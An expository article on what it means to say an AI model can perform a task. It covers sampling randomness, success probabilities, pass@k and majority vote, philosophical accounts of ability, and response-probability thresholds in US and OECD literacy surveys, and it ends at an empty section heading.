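# What it means to say that an AI model can perform a task: success thresholds, pass@k and majority vote

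## Why the same model succeeds and fails at the same task

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can perform some task, such as fixing a bug in a program, proving a theorem or booking a flight on a website. Developers publish these claims when they release a model, buyers use them to choose products, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous. Most of the claims are based on tests in which the model often tries each task only once. Yet on many tasks, the same model succeeds in some tries and fails in others, even when nothing has changed between them. Saying that a model "can" perform a task is therefore ambiguous until someone states how often it must succeed, in how many tries, and with what help in picking out the successful ones.

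Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. An agent is a language model run inside a software loop, called the harness, that turns the model's text into actions (such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a button) and feeds the results back to the model.

### How the outputs come to differ

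A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each token the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Separate software, called the decoder, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

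*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund request. The agent has four possible next steps, each treated as a single token and given a score. It can look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so the agent looks up the order in a little under two out of three attempts and denies the request in about one out of fifty. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it. The probability of looking up the order is 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

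Drawing a different token often changes only the wording. But the model computes each token's probabilities from the text so far, so an early difference alters the odds of everything after it, and a long answer has more places where one can occur. If the most probable token had a probability of 99.9 percent at each of 1,000 steps, an attempt would follow the top choice throughout only about 37 percent of the time. An agent's actions also affect what it reads next, so two attempts that differ by a word may open different files and continue from different information. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one model scored 0.80 out of 1 in one run and 0.10 in another.

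A model can still give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and since computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Beyond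 Reproducibility* (2026) measured these rounding errors on several kinds of chip and found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1, where the model is nearly certain, and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines the effects of randomness in 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. In one task, the agent had to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.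 The two continuations mean almost the same thing, and no reader could have predicted from them which run would succeed. The study tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, running the whole collection ten times with each. Scores for the same combination varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs.

### Attempts, configurations and the success probability

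An attempt is one run of a model on one task, scored as a success or a failure. The checker that scores it can be a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or a person. The result depends partly on what the checker counts as success. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8 percent on 50 tasks when unfinished work earned partial credit, and 87.2 percent when only complete solutions counted.

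A configuration is everything that stays the same from one attempt to the next: the model version, the prompt, the tools and harness, the token limit and the sampling settings. These details can matter as much as the choice of model. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, scored 61.8 percent in *cua-speedrun* with one harness and 75.6 percent with another. At medium effort, it scored higher with the first harness. Lowering the temperature reduces randomness but does not always improve results. Bjarnason and colleagues saw one model's score fall from 31.4 to 20.4 percent when they lowered its temperature from 1 to 0.

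The task's surroundings also have to stay fixed, because they affect how often a model succeeds. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models the same instructions in two versions of a simulated set of phone apps. One version was clean, and the other contained ordinary problems, such as an email from an acquaintance that contradicted the user's wishes, or an error message that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through. The average success rate fell from 69.5 percent in the clean version to 31.3 percent in the other, although the correct outcome was the same in both.

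Once the configuration and the checker are fixed, each task has a success probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed number, though usually an unknown one. Only the outcome varies between attempts. Because p depends on both the task and the configuration, a different model may have a quite different p on the same task. The natural estimate of p is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, which is rough when there are few attempts. A model with p = 0.8 succeeds on all of five attempts about a third of the time, so a tester could easily conclude that it never fails.

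The estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. This assumption can fail if an agent keeps notes from its previous attempt or leaves behind files that make the next one easier. A server fault may also spoil a whole afternoon's attempts together, or the tester may reuse the seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, input and numerical conditions produce the same text token for token, so ten such attempts carry no more information than one.

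### One task and tasks of a kind

"The model can repair this fault" concerns one task and therefore one value of p. "The model can repair faults in software" covers many tasks, each with its own p. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, usually reports only the average of these values. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of a population in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0.8. The average is 0.35, but the model does not succeed 35 percent of the time on any task in the population.

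An average success rate doesn't show how reliably a model performs each task. A model that averages 50 percent on ten tasks may have a success probability of p = 0.5 on every task, or it may always succeed on five and always fail on the other five.

| | p = 0.5 on all ten tasks | p = 1 on five tasks, p = 0 on five |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved in one pass through the ten | usually 3 to 7 | always 5 |
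| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts, on average | 9.7 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts, on average | 0.3 | 5 |

A single run that solves five tasks is consistent with either column, and only repeated attempts at the same tasks can tell them apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*: the scores cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They propose measuring consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task, estimated by the observed success rate. This measure is 0 for the left-hand column and 1 for the right-hand column.

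The difference also bears on how far the result extends to other tasks of the same kind. For M tasks drawn at random from a wider population, with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of p from task to task and E[p(1 − p)] is the average randomness within a task. More attempts shrink only the second term. If all tasks of the kind have p = 0.5, τ² is zero and enough attempts at ten of them will pin down the average as closely as anyone likes. If half are certain successes and half certain failures, a thousand attempts at each of the ten still leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points, because the uncertainty is about the tasks nobody has tried. And if the ten were an unrepresentative choice to begin with, the formula does not apply and more attempts will not help.

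Real models come close to the right-hand column in some tests and fall well short of it in others. GPT-6 Astra was nearly all-or-nothing in *cua-speedrun*. In five attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. An older agent, built on GPT-5, was much less consistent in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). It solved about 78 percent of its tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 percent in all ten, so it both succeeded and failed on about 42 percent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of those every time. Results appear even less consistent in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where only 26 of 699 pairings of a model and a coding task earned full marks in all five runs and 14 earned nothing in all five. However, that benchmark gives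 partial credit, so many of the remaining pairings may be consistently partial solutions rather than a mix of successes and failures.

A model's overall score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5 percent in each of two runs over 278 tasks, yet 17.3 percent of the tasks had different outcomes. About half would have changed if the model had a 52.5 percent chance of success on every task, and none would have changed if it always succeeded or always failed on each one. Models with the same average can also differ in how consistently they solve individual tasks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.72 percent over three attempts. GLM-5.2 solved 22.22 percent of the tasks all three times, compared with 15.28 percent for Kimi-K3, while Kimi-K3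 solved slightly more tasks at least once. Some of that gap may be luck, since there were only three attempts per task, but *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, found a similar difference. Two models each succeeded in about 59 percent of attempts; one solved 50.7 percent of the tasks in all three runs, and the other solved 42.5 percent.

### From success probability to "can"

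Evaluators use several criteria to judge from a model's attempts whether it can do a task. A success threshold is a fixed value, such as 50, 67 or 80 percent, that the success rate p must reach before the model counts as able to do the task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. A majority vote takes the most common final answer among k attempts, even if fewer than half gave it, and scores only that answer.

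Suppose a model repairs a particular fault in a program in 30% of a very large number of independent attempts under one configuration, giving an estimate for p of 0.3. Ten more attempts would produce three successes on average. A programmer who can run the software's tests after each attempt will probably have a working repair within a few tries. Someone who has to install the first repair without checking it has a 70% chance of ending up with a program that is still broken. Whether we say the model can repair the fault therefore depends on whether the user can check its attempts and try again.

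## What the word "can" asserts

Many of the examples philosophers use when they debate the meaning of "can" involve people who succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court and has no racket. She has the general ability to hit a serve but not the specific ability to hit one now. Claims about what AI models can do are usually general in the same way. Someone who says "the model can repair this fault" is not predicting that its next attempt will succeed. The main accounts of ability differ over what must be true of a person's other attempts, including those the person never makes.

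### Ability as possibility

On the simplest account, a person can do something if there is at least one relevant possible situation in which the person does it. A situation is relevant if it keeps certain facts about the actual situation fixed, while others may vary. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, she can't ride it when we hold the theft fixed, but she can when we hold fixed only her body and training. The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed versions of this account in the 1970s, in which the context of a conversation determines which facts to hold fixed. For an AI model, the fixed facts would be the task and the configuration, and the model could do the task if its success probability were above zero.

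That condition is very easy to meet. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoder excludes unlikely tokens, a language model has some chance of writing any text that fits within its token limit. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and gives every token in its vocabulary the same chance at each step. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real model produces, but they argue that it has very few abilities.

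Anthony Kenny argued in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities* (1976) that possibility is not enough for ability. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, which shows that hitting it was possible, but he still lacks the ability to do it. Kenny's other example is a pack of cards lying face down. He can pick out a card that is red or black on request, because every card is one or the other, but he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one.

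The possibility account does not allow this combination. If Kenny can pick a card that is red or black, there is a relevant situation in which he picks one. If the card in that situation is red, the account implies that he can pick a red card. If it is black, the account implies that he can pick a black card. Either way, the account implies that he has an ability he doesn't have. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, strengthens the point with the example of a darts player who can hit the board, and so can hit one square millimetre or another, but may be unable to hit any particular one. Similarly, a model that guesses at multiple-choice questions can choose one of the four answers, but we wouldn't say that it can choose the right one.

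Defenders of the possibility account can answer the darts example by giving up the rule that people are able to do whatever they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not help with the card example, because the rule it breaks holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. Mark Brown replied in 1988 by replacing the single situation with a set of situations. On views of this kind, a person must succeed reliably across a set of similar situations, so one lucky hit is not enough. Kenny picks a red or black card in every situation in such a set, but he picks a red card in only some of them.

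### Succeeding if one tries

On the conditional account, which goes back to David Hume in 1748, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. This explains how people can have abilities that they almost never use. For example, Sylvia, a professor in the middle of giving a talk, can take off her shoes and leave the room, although she is extremely unlikely to do so (Mandelkern, 2023, *Chance, Ability, and Control*). A minimum on how likely someone is to do a thing would therefore be a poor test of whether they can do it.

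Lucky successes are a problem for the conditional account too. Suppose a five-year-old throws a dart wildly at the bullseye and hits it. She tried and succeeded, so the account implies that she was able to do it. Kenny rejected this kind of inference. He could never remember whether "seize" was an exception to the rule "i before e", so he guessed, and was right half the time. Even when he got it right, he said, he could not spell the word. Mandelkern argues that ability does not require control over the outcome, based on people's judgments of how probable it is that someone is able to do something chancy. *Abilities and Success* treats Kenny's examples as exceptions to the rule that success shows ability, but still defends a kind of conditional account.

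Part of this dispute may be about the difference between general and specific ability. Mandelkern's child says that she can hit the bullseye "on this throw", whereas Kenny's darts player lacks a general ability. Jaster allows that people may, in some sense, have the specific ability to do whatever they did, but denies that this holds for general abilities. By the same reasoning, one correct proof shows that a model was able to produce it on that attempt, but doesn't show whether the model can prove theorems of that kind.

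Before the dart leaves the child's hand, it is also unclear whether the conditional "if she tries, she'll succeed" is true. Mandelkern lists several answers from theories of conditionals. The conditional is neither determinately true nor determinately false according to Robert Stalnaker's theory, very unlikely to be true according to Bas van Fraassen's, and false according to Lewis's. Lewis's theory requires success in all the situations that are most like the actual one except that the person tries. A model that repairs a fault in 30 percent of attempts would fail this requirement, and so would one that repairs it in 95 percent, if the failures come only from the random choice of tokens.

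Other counterexamples don't involve chance. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which look to him like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to make that choice. In the opposite direction, a person may be able to do something only by not trying. If David tries to breathe normally for five minutes, he will think about his breathing and fail. In 2017, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a revision for such cases, under which a person can do something if there is some available action that, if they tried it, would lead them to do the thing in question. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to play the piano. The revision depends on what counts as "available", and one objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that this is itself a notion of ability.

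### Succeeding often enough

Jaster keeps the link between trying and succeeding but replaces the conditional with a proportion. A person has an ability if the person succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do the thing. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate:

modal success rate = situations with the intention and a success / all situations with the intention

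The modal success rate covers possible attempts as well as actual ones. Jaster distinguishes it from a person's track record, which is the proportion of their actual attempts that succeeded and is only evidence of the modal success rate. Likewise, an AI model's observed success rate is only evidence of its success probability p. The formula also applies to people who cannot even try. A patient in a coma forms no intention to raise an arm in any situation where the coma continues, so the denominator is zero, there is no success rate, and the patient lacks the ability.

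This account gives the answers Kenny wanted, provided that the threshold for "sufficiently high" is set high enough. The hopeless darts player hits the bullseye in very few of the relevant situations. A person who intends to draw a red card from a face-down pack succeeds about half the time, which Jaster describes as mere luck, so a threshold of "at least 50 percent" would credit Kenny with the ability to do it. At a minimum, the threshold has to exceed the success rate of guessing, which is 25 percent for a question with four options and practically zero for a long computer program.

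A proportion also allows abilities to come in degrees. A weather forecaster who is right nine times out of ten is better than one who is right half the time. But people also differ in how well they do a thing when they succeed, and Jaster suggests a simple model that combines the two:

overall success rate = m × R + n × A

R is reliability, A is the quality of the performances, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. For an archer, usually only reliability counts, while for a pianist playing a difficult piece, quality may matter more. Testers face a similar choice when they decide whether to give an AI agent partial credit for unfinished work.

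### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional account to machine learning. They define a language model as its architecture and parameters (the numbers learned in training). They count everything else, including the prompt and the sampling settings, as "background conditions". On their view, a capability is a property of the model itself, while a success probability also depends on the model's configuration.

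Harding and Sharadin begin with a view they attribute to most people in the field, that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of test questions. They object that a model may succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They also cite real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the sentences shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

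To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. They say a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its outputs are reliably successful across test questions when the goal of doing the task best explains them. They call a model's output being best explained by that goal "trying" for convenience, and take no position on whether models have intentions. In their behavioural test for trying, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in "23 + 34", and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead.

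An evaluation then proceeds in four steps:

1. Write many test questions for the capability.
2. Run the model on them under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Check whether there is any set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

The procedure separates how likely a model is to try the intended task from how likely it is to succeed when it tries. An ordinary score combines the two. Worked examples in a prompt can increase the first likelihood, and having the model write out its reasoning increases the second. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it much less likely to try to write hate speech while leaving it just as able to do so.

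Harding and Sharadin discuss several objections. Behaviour alone can't settle what best explains an output, so evaluators may have to examine the computations inside the model. In some tasks, such as translation, every change to the wording may matter, in which case the second half of the test can't be applied. If a model tries on only a few questions, its outputs on those questions are weak evidence. Lehrer's example of the red sweets also has a counterpart in AI. If training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to write hate speech, we would probably say that it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the idea of available actions from the 2017 revision, and measuring availability by the probability that the model will produce a text that counts as the action. This makes availability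 a matter of degree, but they set no minimum probability.

Randomness also complicates the behavioural test, which requires the same output after an irrelevant change. A model that samples its tokens may give different outputs to the same prompt, so a tester would have to compare how often each answer appears over many attempts. The account also requires reliability across different questions, not across repeated attempts at the same one, so it has the same limitation as an average success rate.

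### Competence, performance and propensity

Linguists and cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A language model's score can likewise rise with a better prompt or different sampling settings, even though its parameters haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions that suit it best, even if the prompts then differ between models.

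A claim about competence is therefore a claim about the best configuration, and a poor score in one configuration is limited evidence against it. A buyer may care more about the configuration that the developer sells. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce them, but the product combining the model and the filter would lack it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies similar caution to individual test questions. Because a model may fail a question due to unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer, the paper defines a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar questions.

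Propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, and it also affects the success rate. If t is the chance that a model tries a task, s is its chance of success when it tries, and c is its chance of succeeding by coincidence when it doesn't, then

p = t × s + (1 − t) × c

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 90 percent of attempts and succeeds in 90 percent of the rest. If refusals count as failures, its success rate is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. An evaluator who discards the refusals will report 90 percent. The 9 percent figure estimates how often the harm would occur under the tested configuration, while the 90 percent figure is closer to how often it could occur if someone found a way around the refusals.

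Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a mathematical form to the difference between capability and propensity. They start from item response theory (IRT), the statistical theory of tests, which gives the chance of a right answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In a common version of it,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

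Here θ is the capability, b is the difficulty, and a is the discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. More capability always helps. With a propensity such as caution, a model can have too much or too little, so the researchers multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500, which have average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model will take the certain $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, even if both can calculate these averages.

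The researchers tested the formula on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. A wrong answer may therefore reflect an unsuitable propensity, which greater capability would not necessarily correct.

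### How often is enough

The accounts of ability correspond roughly to criteria that evaluators use:

| Account | What it requires | Closest criterion | Success probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Success in at least one relevant situation | Pass@k with a very large k | Anything above 0 |
| Conditional, on Lewis's theory | Success in all the closest situations in which the model tries | Pass^k with a very large k | 1 |
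| Success rate | Success in enough of the situations in which the model tries | A success threshold | Depends on the context |

The match is imperfect, because the usual criteria count every attempt, whether or not the model tried. Majority vote has no counterpart in the table, because it adds a step that chooses among the model's answers. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model. A model with a voting procedure would then have abilities of its own. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, which fits the case of the programmer who can test each repair and try again.

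None of these accounts specifies a success threshold between 0 and 1. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning in language models, uses a lower bound, δ, on the success probability to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses", but δ can be any value above 0, up to and including 1. Harding and Sharadin require a model to succeed "reliably" and say that the threshold depends on the capability. They note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

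Jaster compares "can" with "tall", which requires a different minimum height for a two-year-old than for a basketball player. Someone who has driven only once or twice may truthfully answer "yes" to "Can you drive?" when a car needs to be moved across an empty parking lot, and "no" when it needs to be driven through a crowded city.

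## Fixed success rates in human testing

American educational testers began using success thresholds in the early 1980s to describe what people with a given test score could do. A reading score of 275 out of 500 means little to most people unless testers add, for example, that someone with that score can follow the instructions in an appliance warranty. But some people with that score will get the warranty question wrong, so the testers had to decide how probable a right answer must be before they would say "can". They call this threshold the response probability (RP), and RP80 means an 80 percent chance of a right answer. The main surveys have used 50, 65, 67 and 80 percent at different times.

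### How a question gets its place on the scale

Response probabilities come from item response theory (IRT), which places people and questions on the same scale. In its two-parameter model, a person with ability θ answers a question with difficulty b and discrimination a correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a person's ability equals the question's difficulty, θ − b is zero and P is one half. A question's difficulty is therefore the ability at which people have a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88 percent chance of success if the discrimination is 2, but a 62 percent chance if it is 0.5.

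If a question had extremely high discrimination, its curve would look like a step. Everyone above the difficulty would succeed and everyone below it would fail, so the testers' choice of threshold would hardly matter. Real questions have much lower discrimination. In *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* (2001), Andrew Kolstad analyzed the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, which tested about 26,000 American adults on everyday reading tasks. Even the most discriminating of the survey's 165 tasks left the outcome uncertain for anyone who scored between about 250 and 350 on its 500-point scale.

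Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly. Statisticians estimate them from the pattern of right and wrong answers, by looking for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Because each question has its own curve, people don't all have to answer the same ones. A typical adult in the 1992 survey attempted only 11 of the 41 tasks on the prose scale, which covers continuous text such as newspaper articles. Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, c, for the chance that someone with very little ability guesses correctly:

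P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Only two of the 41 prose tasks were multiple choice, so guessing mattered little in that survey.

To place a question on the scale at a chosen response probability, testers solve the two-parameter formula for θ:

position = b + ln(RP / (1 − RP)) / a

The logarithm is 0 at RP50, 0.71 at RP67 and 1.39 at RP80. Raising the response probability therefore moves every question up the scale. Because the formula divides by a, questions with low discrimination move the furthest, and this can reverse the order of two questions:

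| | Steep question (a = 2, b = 0.5) | Gradual question (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Position at RP50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Position at RP67 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| Position at RP80 | 1.19 | 2.77 |

The gradual question is easier than the steep one at RP50 but harder at RP80, and the order changes at about RP58. Both orders are correct because the two curves cross. A person with an ability of 0.25 has a 53 percent chance of answering the gradual question correctly and a 38 percent chance on the steep one. For a person with an ability of 2, the chances are 73 and 95 percent.

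Some of the real tasks also changed order, so which of two tasks counts as harder can depend on the response probability. In Kolstad's maps of the prose scale, finding the theme of a short poem is at 305 at RP50, below contrasting two editorials, at 326. At RP80, the poem task is at 363, above the editorials task at 360.

### Where 80, 65, 67 and 50 percent came from

Testers traditionally described a question by its 50 percent point. In 1982, Bock, Mislevy and Woodson argued for a higher standard when describing what pupils can do, and proposed the 80 percent point, which they called the "mastery threshold". As Kolstad recounts in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (2018), their paper influenced Al Beaton, who adopted 80 percent for the 1983–84 reading test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's regular survey of schoolchildren. A 1985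 literacy survey of young adults took the value from NAEP, and the 1992 adult survey kept it, partly to make the two sets of results comparable.

By then, NAEP had already stopped using the 80 percent threshold. When the staff applied it to the 1986 mathematics test, too few questions fell at the top level of the scale, so they chose 65 percent, midway between 80 and 50. Eugene Johnson, NAEP's technical director, called this value arbitrary in a 1994 memo, but argued that it meant a reasonably high chance of success and matched students' actual performance better. In the 1992 writing test, even 65 percent had put the highest score category on most tasks well beyond the reach of the vast majority of students. In 1995, NAEP adopted 74 percent for multiple-choice questions, to allow for guessing, and kept 65 percent for the rest.

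The board that sets NAEP's policies had a similar problem finding questions to illustrate its "Advanced" level. Few questions qualified at the 65 percent threshold, so it went back to 50 percent. In both cases the testers lowered the threshold because of where the questions fell on the scale, not because they had changed their minds about what it takes to be able to answer a question.

The 67 percent value is common in standard setting, in which a panel of experts decides what score a person needs for a label such as "basic" or "proficient". Many panels use the bookmark method. Each panelist receives a booklet of questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, and imagines a person who only just deserves the label. The panelist then bookmarks the first question that this person would not be likely to answer correctly, and that question's position on the scale determines the minimum score. The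 method's designers recommend defining "likely" as 67 percent, partly because panelists find two chances in three easier to imagine than a value such as 57.3 percent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also moved from 80 percent, which it used in its earlier international surveys of adult literacy, to 67 percent in its current Survey of Adult Skills, part of a programme known as PIAAC. It made the change to bring the survey into line with PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. The change did not affect anyone's estimated proficiency, but it lowered the questions' positions on the scale. A literacy question called "Summer Streets" is at 369 when the success rate is set at 80 percent and at 350 when it is set at 67, so a person who scores 360 is below the question at 80 percent and above it at 67.

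The 2023 round of the survey still used 67 percent. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, a person who scores 300 has a 67 percent chance of correctly answering a literacy question placed at 300, a 95 percent chance at 250 and a 28 percent chance at 350.

### The same answers, different literacy levels

The 1992 survey's analysts divided the prose scale into five levels, with boundaries at 225, 275, 325 and 375. They based the boundaries on what the tasks demanded, such as whether the reader had to find one fact or combine several, and how much misleading information the text contained. The boundaries also depended on the analysts' choice of RP80 to place the tasks on the scale. The first report on the survey put 21 percent of adults in Level 1 and another 26 percent in Level 2, and described them as at risk because of their limited skills. It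 included a map of the tasks but did not mention the 80 percent criterion. Most of the adults in these two levels had said they could read and write English "well" or "very well".

Kolstad recalculated the levels to see how much of this picture was due to the 80 percent criterion. He first used regressions to predict the difficulty of 71 prose tasks from their demands on the reader, at each of 15 response probabilities from 20 to 90 percent. He then made up a set of typical tasks for each level, so that their predicted positions at 80 percent reproduced the original boundaries. Finally, he predicted where the same tasks would fall at the other response probabilities, and put the new boundaries halfway between the averages for neighbouring levels. This kept the kinds of task in each level much the same while the required chance of success changed.

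| Response probability | Boundary between Levels 1 and 2 | Boundary between Levels 4 and 5 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 408 | 32% | 33% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| 80% | 225 | 375 | 20% | 27% | 32% | 18% | 3% |
| 70% | 209 | 354 | 15% | 21% | 31% | 24% | 9% |
| 65% | 202 | 345 | 13% | 19% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| 60% | 195 | 336 | 12% | 17% | 28% | 28% | 16% |
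| 50% | 183 | 320 | 9% | 13% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| 35% | 164 | 295 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 142 | 261 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 62% |

The percentages are shares of US adults, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Every row uses the same answers from the same people. Lowering the response probability from 80 to 50 percent raises the share of adults in the top level from 3 to 24 percent and reduces the share in the two lowest levels from 47 to 22 percent. Lowering it only to 65 percent, the value NAEP uses, moves the boundaries down by 23 to 30 points, about half the width of a level. By comparison, the standard error of the population's average prose score was 0.7 points.

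The 3 percent and the 24 percent refer to nearly the same kinds of task, but not exactly the same, because the readability of the text starts to help predict how hard a task is at response probabilities below about 60 percent. The descriptions of the levels would then have to mention readability.

In September 1993, the *New York Times* printed three sample tasks from the survey and reported that about half of those tested could not answer a question harder than the one shown. One of the three, the appliance warranty task, was at 275 on the prose scale. As Kolstad points out, 52 percent of adults scored 275 or higher, but 72 percent answered the warranty question correctly. The reporter had counted people with less than an 80 percent chance of success as unable to do the task.

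The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), a report by a committee advising the US Department of Education, gives a similar example, in which the task was to write a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. The task's difficulty is 280 at RP80, which puts it in Level 3, but 264 at RP67 and 246 at RP50, which both put it in Level 2. The committee calculated that about 55 percent of the people in Level 2 would write the letter correctly. It recommended that reports on later surveys show that people at every level have some chance of success on a task.

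RP80 also differs from getting 80 percent of a level's questions right, though the two are easy to confuse. Kolstad imagines someone who correctly answers every task in Levels 1 and 2, the easiest nine of the eleven tasks in Level 3, and nothing harder. This person would score 268, too low for Level 3. Someone with an 80 percent chance of success on Level 3 tasks would usually succeed on some harder tasks too, which would raise their score.

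### Mastery and the two kinds of error

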